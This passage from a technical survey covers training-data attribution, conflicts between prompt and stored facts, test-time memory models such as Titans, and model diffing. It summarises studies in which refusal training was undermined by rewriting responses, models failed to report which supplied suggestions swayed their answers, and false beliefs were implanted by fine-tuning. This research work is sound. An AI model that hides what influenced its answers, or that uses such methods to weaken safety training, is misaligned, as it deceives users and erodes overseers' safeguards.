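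Distractors did more damage than repetition. Averaged over the five document counts, they cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.06. This is partly because distractors are short. The methods average the scores of a document's tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens, compared with about 240 for a document that teaches the fact, so a few relevant tokens raise a distractor's average much more. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose to 0.44. The distractors may also have some real influence, since they train the model to end this phrase with v7. But the answer doesn't depend on them, because models trained without distractors answered every question correctly once each fact had at least five documents.

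BM25 did best. It is a standard search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The task was easy for BM25 because the name "f7" occurs in every document about f7 and in no others, not even the distractors, and the sorting rules share unusual property words with their questions. BM25 also took only a few seconds, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler scores took about 39 hours on one GPU for 5,000 documents. But BM25 does not use the model, so it would produce the same ranking for a model that had not trained on any of these documents.

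### A few tokens in a long average

Yu and colleagues traced the poor recall to how standard methods combine token scores. Only a few of the roughly 240 tokens in a document state what f7 returns. The document's gradient is an average over all its tokens, so the others dilute the evidence from those few.

The usual loss makes this worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With cross-entropy, the push on that token's output score has a strength of $1-p$. With a different loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, the strength is always 1. The same factor relates the full gradients:

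$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

After training, the model is usually confident about v7 when it reads a document about f7. If v7 has a probability $p$ of 0.99, cross-entropy multiplies its gradient by 0.01. For an irrelevant, unpredictable word with a probability of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8, which is 80 times as large. Suppose v7 would score 10 under the log-odds loss and the irrelevant word would score 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the irrelevant word counts four times as much as the token that states the fact.

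The better a model has learned a document, the smaller that document's gradient is, and the harder it is to recognize the document from it. The French lesson's zero influence in the two-weight memory is an extreme case of this.

To repair the methods, Yu and colleagues computed the gradients with the log-odds loss and scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. For Grad-Dot with 50 documents per fact and distractors, recall was 0.01 before the repair, 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the full repair raised average recall over all the tasks by 35 to 72 percentage points. The sorting rules remained difficult for the gradient methods. The best of them, EK-FAC, had an average recall of 0.55 on these rules after the repair, while BM25 found every document.

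The repaired score no longer follows from the derivation of influence functions. Training used cross-entropy, so giving a document more weight would scale its whole cross-entropy gradient, including the factor $1-p$. The benchmark shows that the repaired score is better at finding documents that state a fact. Retraining would be needed to test whether it is also better at finding documents the answer depends on.

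### Stating a fact and causing an answer

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on sentences about real people, places and things, then chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. For each attribution method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. They chose 11,522 because that many examples were annotated as stating one of the facts.

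| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |
| Grad-Dot, original | 8% | 7 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All examples annotated as stating the facts | 100% | 9 |

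The log-odds loss improved all three gradient methods by this measure too, but selecting the top tokens made little difference. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that removing every example annotated as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the examples selected by EK-FAC lowered it by 46. The EK-FAC selection included just 28% of the annotated examples.

Some of the examples EK-FAC chose seem to have taught the model how to answer a type of question. Removing the examples chosen with the log-odds loss also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by about 8 to 15 points, while accuracy on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points. The model may also have inferred some answers from related information. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who found that models recalled facts without any matching text that mentioned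 both names. They attributed this to the models' general preference for certain answers and to transfer from related facts. The annotations may also have missed some sentences that state the 50 facts.

Recall on CATT is therefore a good test of attribution only because the invented facts had no other possible source. For real facts, a method can find most of the text that states an answer and still miss most of what the answer depends on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for sources that support an output from the search for data that shaped it. A reader checking a claim needs supporting sources, which BM25 may be good enough to find, while an engineer who wants to know why the model made the claim needs the data that shaped it.

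Before testing attribution, Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check which sentences a model had learned a particular fact or grammatical construction from. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained it. If only the model trained on those sentences learned it, a good attribution method should rank them highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

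### Agreement between methods

Different attribution methods often point to different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's activations, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. For each pair of methods, the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only for pairs that combined word matching with text embeddings.

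Even closely related methods may disagree on whether a document helped or harmed an answer. The rankings from influence functions and from plain gradient similarity had almost no correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The predictor could keep or reverse a method's order for each question, so the two orders were probably similar on some questions and opposite on others.

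EK-FAC and Grad-Dot both use the document's cross-entropy gradient, so both give too little weight to the tokens the model has learned best. They can therefore agree on a ranking that is inaccurate.

### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

Luo and colleagues tested whether influence scores measure what a training example contributes to a model's behaviour. They mainly studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four open models by influence, then retrained the models with the top 2.5% either deleted or given double weight. If the scores measured contribution, deleting these examples should have weakened the behaviour and doubling their weight should have strengthened it. The effects were weak, varied from model to model and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

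The experiment was repeated with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The ordinary model scored 0.841 on the safety test HarmBench, where higher is better. Deleting the examples that should have helped most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples should have raised the score, but lowered it to 0.816.

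Rewriting the same examples had much larger effects. When Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the responses with ones that discouraged refusal, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples. Influence scores can therefore identify good examples to rewrite when teaching a model something new. The result is weak evidence that the original responses taught the model to refuse, because the rewritten responses teach something the originals did not. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting influential ones, to 0.346 and 0.334 respectively.

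Deletion has worked better when a behaviour comes from a distinct part of the training data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless examples and half examples of, for instance, insecure code or bad medical advice. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the wider misalignment that such training causes. Their best method replaced the single test question with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". They argue that a score based on one question favours documents that happen to share its wording.

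Deleting whole documents can also be too coarse. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. Penalizing clusters of high-scoring tokens (about 2% of all tokens) during training cut toxicity to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens in a document contain most of the relevant evidence.

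### When fifty documents teach the same fact

Deleting an influential document may also have little effect because other documents contain the same information. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 if at least one training document states the capital of France, and 0.05 if none does. If fifty documents state it, removing any one of them leaves the probability at 0.95. The leave-one-out test would therefore assign each document zero influence, even though removing all fifty would lower the probability by 0.90.

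We could divide this 0.90 equally, giving each document 0.018. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by averaging a document's effect over every order in which the fifty could be added. We could also give all the credit to the first document used in training, since the later ones added nothing new. Both rules are consistent with everything we could learn from retraining, so "the document responsible" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule. We can't avoid the choice by adding up individual influence scores, because their sum does not equal the effect of the group, as Matlin and colleagues note. The same problem arises with text in the prompt. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that a model can still give an answer after its source is masked if the fact appears elsewhere.

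CATT avoids the question by treating all the documents about a function as one group, so a method gets a full score for finding all fifty. It is easier to test whether a group is responsible, because we can remove the whole group and retrain the model. But the experiment with real facts suggests that the whole group can be hard to identify, because removing every annotated statement of a fact often didn't change the model's answer.

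### A source without a location

Finding the documents that taught a model a fact does not show where the model stores it. The influence score adds up contributions from many layers, and we could list them separately. A large contribution from one layer would mean that changing its weights affects the model's predictions of both the document and the answer. As with direct edits, this shows where a change would work, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. Matlin and colleagues argue that explaining how data shapes a model's computation requires a separately validated account that links the data to the model's representations and behaviour.

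In the function task, a method can find the source documents without identifying where the model stores the answer. Fine-tuning changed both the LoRA corrections and the embeddings of the new names, such as f7. Yu and colleagues calculated influence from the LoRA corrections alone, and the repaired versions of EK-FAC and Grad-Dot still found nearly every source document. But the answer could have been stored in the embedding of f7, which they left out, just as embeddings stored answers in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues. BM25 found the same documents without using any weights.

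## Facts given in the prompt and memories written during use

Testing whether a model used a passage in its prompt is much easier than testing whether it used a training document, because we can delete the passage, run the model again and compare the answers without retraining. The comparison shows whether the passage changed the answer, but not always whether the model took a fact from it. The distinction between prompt and weights is also less clear in some newer models, which contain a small memory that updates its own weights as the model processes text.

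### "Paris is the capital of Italy"

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". It counts "Italy" as an answer from the context and "France" as one from the weights. At the end of the prompt, attention can copy content from the word "Italy" into the residual stream. The weights stay the same, so whatever in them favours "France" can still influence the answer.

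Suppose the stored fact adds 6 to the output score of "France" and the passage adds 8 to the score of "Italy". If we consider only these two words, softmax gives "Italy" a probability of 88%. If the passage adds only 5, the probability falls to 27%, and if we delete the passage, it falls to about 0.2%. The stored fact contributes 6 in all three cases. In a real model the two contributions also affect each other, because normalization rescales their sum and later layers process the combined result.

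Models usually follow a fluent passage even when it contradicts what they have stored. They did so 96% of the time in a 2024 experiment cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). But a passage can suppress a stored fact without offering an alternative. In another experiment the paper cites, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), six models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, whether or not that text was relevant. So a passage about medieval poetry could stop a model from naming the director of *The Dark Knight*. Deleting the passage would bring the name back, which would show that the passage had affected the answer without containing any fact about the film.

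The removal test can also miss a passage that the model did use. If the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, the model may copy "France" from that sentence. Deleting the sentence still leaves the answer unchanged, because the weights supply the same word.

Attention weights don't resolve these cases. One attention head might give "Italy" a weight of 0.6 and add 0.5 to its score, while another gives it a weight of 0.1 and adds 3, because the effect also depends on the value vector and the matrices that process it. Later MLP layers may then overwrite what attention copied. It is also risky to label heads as carriers of either context or stored facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

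### Whether models report what influenced them

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a piece of information influenced a model's answer by removing it, then checked whether the model reported that influence correctly. They first asked a question with information that pointed to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or a web search result. They then asked the same question four times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or did not give it even with the information. They left out the remaining cases, in which the model gave the answer twice without the information.

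By this definition, information that pushes a model towards a third answer is non-influential, so the measure would miss the effect of the poetry passage. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model may have relied on the information internally even when its answer does not change.

The researchers tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions with user suggestions, and instructed the models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. The models adopted a wrong suggestion in at most 6% of cases on trivia questions and at most 12% on questions about common misconceptions. When a suggestion did change the answer, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it only 1 to 31% of the time, including 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1-sol. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the suggestions that changed its answer, but it also credited 65% of those that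 made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential cases that the model acknowledges and the share of non-influential cases that it correctly leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, and the best of the eleven models scored 0.66.

Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller open models to acknowledge influential suggestions more accurately. Their method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, replaces only the final line with one that matches the measured influence, and fine-tunes the model on the result with LoRA. Before training, Qwen3-8B acknowledged none of the influential suggestions on the main test set. After training, it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential ones. A control with shuffled labels stayed at chance, so learning the format was not enough. Training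 the model to mention the influence in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74, but balanced accuracy in the final answer, which is what the user reads, stayed at 0.50.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for several kinds of information. CREDIT trains on four kinds, the fourth being retrieved passages.

| Information | In CREDIT's training data? | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | CREDIT |
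|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User's claim to be an expert | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tools, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. On long passages written to argue for a wrong answer, CREDIT raised the score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

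The task is easier than the overall scores suggest, because a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because a model seldom reaches a wrong suggested answer on its own. CREDIT is more useful when the answer and the suggestion agree, where this rule can only score 0.50. In those cases, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. The trained model may still be estimating whether it would have reached the answer without the suggestion, with no access to how it actually produced the answer. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it introspects.

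### False facts in the prompt and in the weights

Slocum and colleagues had found that models often gave up a false fact from the prompt when challenged, but kept most facts implanted by training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a fact in the prompt behave like one implanted by training. They fine-tuned one Qwen3-8B model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, with a tag before each document stating its fact. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag. They compared this model with the original model given the same prompt, and with 25 models each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

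One of the false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The tasks included planning a trip to Canada's capital and estimating its height above sea level. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" if it followed the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model scored close to zero on these tasks, mostly because its answers named the prompt as the source when they followed the false fact, which is arguably better for a user.

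The tag-trained model nearly matched the separately trained models on questions about a fact's consequences and on numerical estimates, except for events dated after the original model's training data ended. The more facts it had trained on, the better it adopted new ones. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

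In one test, however, the tag-trained model gave up facts more often than the separately trained models did. The user in this test asked whether the model was sure and then claimed that authoritative references stated the opposite. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the tag-trained model for using the fact without mentioning the tag narrowed the gap but did not close it. This reward also makes the belief rate harder to interpret, since a model can learn to stop mentioning the tag without treating the fact any differently.

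Sutradhar and Roger therefore also examined the activations, using the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. In the original model, false facts produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the tag-trained model, a false fact in the tag looked much like a true one. The original model would not write as if the false fact were true, so the researchers had it process text from the tag-trained model, which could have affected the comparison. They found a similar pattern when the models only read the prompt. But the absence of these words is limited evidence of belief, and the tag training may work less well in larger models. A 27-billion-parameter model followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it followed the fact without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

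Even when both kinds of model give the same answer, the tag-trained model gets the fact from the prompt, while a separately trained model has it in its weights, where it can affect other knowledge. The tag-trained model loses the fact when someone deletes the tag, because its training changed only how it treats the tag's contents. The separately trained models became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the tag-trained model kept most of this ability.

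### A memory that changes while it reads

In ordinary attention, every token in the prompt keeps its own key and value, so a later sentence doesn't overwrite an earlier one. But storage grows with the length of the text, and computation grows with the square of that length. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed a family of models that use attention for recent text and compress older text into a fixed-size neural memory, a small MLP whose weights change during use. The rest of the model's weights stay fixed after ordinary training ends, including the matrices that turn each token into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$.

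For each token, the memory takes a gradient step towards returning $v_t$ when it receives $k_t$:

$$\ell_t = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $M$ is the memory and its weights. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's prediction is far off. The momentum term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries part of the previous update forward, so the memory also records what comes just after a surprising token. The decay $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything stored so far and erases it if $\alpha_t$ reaches 1. The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the token. To read from the memory, the model passes it a query and takes the output without changing any weights.

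We can follow one token through these equations using the two-weight memory, which is linear and therefore much simpler than an MLP. Suppose the previous token wrote the capital of France into an empty memory, with key (1, 0) and value 1. Both the memory and the last update are then (1, 0). The next token has key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1, and we set $\theta = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

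With $\theta$ at 0.5, the gradient step is (−0.96, −1.28), the same as the delta rule's write in the original example. Momentum adds 0.2 × (1, 0), making the total update (−0.76, −1.28). Decay reduces the old memory to (0.9, 0), and adding the update gives (0.14, −1.28). The new key now returns −0.94, close to its target, while the French key returns 0.14, down from 1. Decay lowered the French key's result by 0.10, momentum raised it by 0.20, and interference lowered it by 0.96, as before.

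The damage continues with the next token, even if the memory already returns the right value for that token and the gradient is zero. With the same settings, decay and momentum move the memory to (−0.026, −1.408), and recall for France falls to about −0.03. By then the model has moved past the token that caused most of the damage.

In a standard language model, interference between stored facts happens during training, before release, and developers can test the result and keep the old version. In a model like Titans, interference can happen whenever someone uses the model. The later pages of a long report may weaken what the memory stored from the first pages, and the memory will differ between two people who give the model different texts. Training can reduce the harm because it shapes the keys and step sizes to help the model predict text. An MLP can also separate keys better than two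 weights can. The harm is usually temporary, since according to *ATLAS* (2025), which builds on Titans, what such a memory has learned typically does not carry over once someone clears it. The weights of this memory are therefore closer to an ordinary model's activations than to its parametric memory.

Removing a passage is also harder to interpret when the memory is written during use. Each write depends on what the memory already returns, so deleting one sentence changes the errors on later sentences and therefore the later writes. Comparing answers with and without the sentence measures all the effects of reading it, so the answer can change even if the memory no longer holds what the sentence said.

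### Memorized but not recalled

Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans could find a short item in more than 2 million tokens of text. They had not published their code when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*, and the three had to fill in several details missing from the original description. Their results were less impressive. The memory raised the score on a film recommendation task (the average of 1 divided by the right film's rank) from 0.34 to 0.44, about the same as the 0.45 of an established model without a memory. Splitting the input into small chunks hurt performance, and the memory only partly made up for it.

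Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could learn from new text by itself. They froze the rest of the model and let only the memory's weights change as the model processed news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy at filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen part produced keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory, but they also name interference as a possible cause. The experiment wasn't able to separate these two causes, and the models were small and only 5 to 6% accurate on this task.

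Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how well a version of Titans recalled individual facts. It memorized all the facts it received, in the sense that its training error converged. But it was right only 0 to 40% of the time when it had to complete a fact freely, depending on the number of facts, and 45 to 85% of the time when it could choose from several answers.

The test used only 10, 25 or 50 facts and vectors of 128 numbers. Zahn and Chana also have an interest in the outcome, because their paper promotes a rival design that keeps facts in an external database and looks them up by an exact key. That design scored 100% on every measure. They attribute the poor recall in Titans to interference between stored facts, but a memory that reproduces every value when given the exact key has not lost those values. Recall may be poor because a question produces a different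 query from the key used in storage, or because the rest of the model hasn't learned to use what the memory returns.

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) gives clearer evidence of such a reading failure in a related design, a one-layer model with about 78,000 parameters that stores associations in a matrix. In many training runs, the model never exceeded about 3% accuracy at recalling values from the prompt. But a linear decoder fitted to the memory of these models could recover about 52% of the associations, compared with about 5% when it used the wrong keys. The models had stored much of the information but had not learned to read it. The same may not be true of Titans, but a similar decoder could test whether it is.

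Recall can be much better when training teaches the rest of the model to use the memory. In *Titan-Llama*, Pan and Behrouz (2026) added such memories to the first four layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and limited attention in those layers to short segments of text. They trained only the added parts, about 1% of the weights. The model found a single hidden item 97% of the time in texts of about 4,000 tokens and 79% at 32,000, twice the longest text it had trained on. With segmented attention and no memory, the figures were 11% and zero. When the model had to answer several queries about one text, its accuracy fell from 97% to 35% as the texts got longer, while the original Llama still scored 84% on the long texts. The other layers kept full attention, so these scores don't show that the memories contained the items. The memories may instead have supplied information that the later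 layers needed to find the items in the text.

### Does the memory store facts at all?

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue that layers of this kind mix information from earlier tokens in a useful way learned during training, rather than storing and retrieving associations. They tested two relatives of Titans, LaCT and ViTTT. Letting the trained memory take more gradient steps on each piece of text made it fit the keys and values better, but made the model's predictions worse. They also retrained models with gradient ascent, which moves the memory's weights in the direction that increases the error. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Reading the memory with the keys instead of the queries gave 16.18.

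The result with gradient ascent is weaker evidence than it appears. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, points out that in these models, which use a simpler loss than Titans, ascent just writes every value with the opposite sign. A network trained this way can learn to flip the sign back when it reads the memory. In the two-weight memory, this would mean storing France as −1 and treating −1 as "Paris", so the fact would still be there. Predictions may have worsened after extra gradient steps simply because the rest of the network had not trained with a memory updated that way. Hu's argument does not explain why queries and keys were interchangeable, which remains the hardest result to reconcile with the view that the layer is a store the model looks things up in.

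Hu also experimented on trained models of another related type, TTT-Linear, using about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Stopping all updates to the memory raised perplexity from 12.77 to 54.18 in the smaller model, so the model depended heavily on what it wrote to memory while processing the text. Removing only the part of the update that depends on the memory's current prediction, while keeping the size of each write the same, raised perplexity by only 2.8%. In the delta rule, that part lets a new value replace an old one under the same key. But the experiment did not include deliberate conflicts between earlier and later facts, so it provides little evidence about how well the model can revise a fact.

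These experiments show that models use their changing memories, and that a related design can hold associations its outputs don't reveal. They don't identify which facts a trained Titans memory contains after reading a document, or which later sentences damaged them. This should be easier in one respect than for ordinary weights, because a researcher can record the starting weights and every write. In the worked example, such a log shows that the French token, including its momentum, contributed 1.1 to the final recall of 0.14, and the next token contributed −0.96. For a real model, the log would list keys and values that earlier layers computed, without labels for the facts, if any, that they represent.

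## Looking for the change inside the model

Someone who has copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for the change inside the model instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Researchers call this model diffing. One approach compares the activations that the two versions compute on the same text. Another splits the weights into parts simple enough to interpret, which might eventually show how an update changed each part. Researchers have used activations to work out what a model's fine-tuning was about, and weight parts to explain a few simple behaviors, such as closing brackets. They haven't yet used either approach to isolate a single memorized fact in a language model or to follow one through an update.

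### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of random web text. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result over all the samples:

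$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\right]$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one text. What remains is a constant push that the fine-tuned model adds whatever it reads.

The researchers used a method called Patchscope to put this push into words. They wrote a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, replaced the activations at the last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a Gemma model trained on false baking advice, the most likely word was "Culinary". They also added the vector to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked the same Gemma model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it gave a method for baking a cake.

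The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. An AI agent had to describe what each model had learned from fine-tuning. Another AI model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

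| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts of the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts of the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false baking advice, identifying the subject as baking was enough for a grade of 2. A higher grade required specific claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 °F. The agent therefore usually identified the subject of the lesson but much less often its content.

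Minder and colleagues suspect that the push is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. In the third, replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm, so its result on web text is hard to interpret. The push resembles the common shift that hid old biographies, but they did not test whether it hides any older facts.

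The push can also fade while the false facts remain. Mixing in one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it a lot. With equal amounts of each, the proportion Slocum and colleagues used to implant their false facts, the agent's average grade fell to 2 or below. Acceptance of the false facts also fell in Llama 3.2 1B, but it fell considerably less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. A model can apparently hold a false fact with little of the constant push, so the push is probably not where it stores the fact.

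Most real fine-tuning covers many subjects and may not leave traces of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared three models with their chat-tuned versions, they found no clear trace, apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in Qwen3 1.7B that were hard to interpret. They didn't have the real chat data and used a public dataset instead, so they could have missed something. Three models, each trained on images and text from one field, such as medicine or food, showed only faint traces. Their training examples were less alike than those in the main study. Broad training did not hide the traces of narrow training, however, since the agent did about as well when it compared a base model with a version that had gone through both chat tuning and training on false facts.

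Later work offers other ways to interpret a difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the difference by a matrix that estimates how a shift at one layer would change the residual stream at the end of the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to turn the difference into sentences. This second method works only if someone can find the relevant change in the activations, and if a translator trained on the original model also works on the fine-tuned one.

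*Diff Mining* (2026) uses only the model's outputs. It runs both versions on general text and ranks tokens by how the fine-tuned model's output scores differ from the original's. Minder and colleagues likewise found that the words they recovered were most relevant in the last layer. If output scores are enough to reveal the subject of the training, finding that subject in a middle layer is weak evidence of where the model stores what it learned.

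### Features shared by two models

An average over thousands of unrelated texts mainly picks up changes that affect nearly all of them. Crosscoders can also find changes that appear only on certain inputs. They build on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one interpretable feature. A crosscoder learns a single list for two models. It turns both models' activations into one set of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate matrix:

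$$\hat x^{\text{base}} = W^{\text{base}} z, \qquad \hat x^{\text{ft}} = W^{\text{ft}} z$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has one direction in the original model, $d_i^{\text{base}}$, and one in the fine-tuned model, $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}$$

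If both models use a feature equally, the ratio is 0.5. If the lengths are 0.1 for the original model and 0.9 for the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.1, so the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* why ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and training favours the ones that reduce the total error most. A feature that reduces the error by 0.5 on one token in a thousand lowers the average error by only 0.0005, far less than a feature that reduces it by 0.01 on every token, even if the rarer feature controls the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

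Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the features for differences between the models and adds a loss that only these features, $z_\Delta$, can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

The researchers also had each model write answers to general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. This let them look for differences between the models without knowing what the fine-tuning was about.

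They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. For each, they took the three reserved features with the most extreme ratios, looked at the texts that activated them, and checked whether adding or subtracting their directions changed the model's behaviour. They found a feature tied to the fine-tuning in all ten models, while the best earlier crosscoder succeeded in six. The method did not find false differences between two identical copies of a Llama model, where every ratio among the reserved features was between 0.492 and 0.506.

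That control can't show whether a crosscoder describes a real difference correctly. Shi and colleagues note that features can appear exclusive to one model partly because of how the crosscoder was trained. It can also be hard to attribute a feature to the fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning texts alone may activate features that ordinary text does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that helps separate the effects of new text and new weights by continuing to train a sparse autoencoder in stages, first on the original model with the new texts, then on the fine-tuned model with the old texts, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new texts.

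Kassem and colleagues came closest to isolating a single fact in the model trained on false baking advice. One feature responded to words such as "cake", "butter", "temperature" and "450". The original Llama model, which had never seen the false documents, correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450 °F. When the researchers added the feature's direction to the original model's activations, it agreed with the claim.

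The same direction also made models talk about cooling and the role of heat in reply to unrelated prompts, so it seems to carry the lesson's baking claims as a group rather than a single memorized fact. The question already named the temperature, so the original model only had to agree. Asking for the temperature without suggesting one would be a harder test. The researchers also didn't trace the older fact, that bakers use 350 °F, from one model to the other.

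### Splitting a matrix into parts

Activations show what a model represents as it processes a text, but not which weights produced that representation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) analyze the weights directly, writing each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, similar to the pieces Palit and colleagues split an update into. Each part responds to input along its read direction and pushes the output along its write direction. In an associative memory, these directions would correspond to a key and a value.

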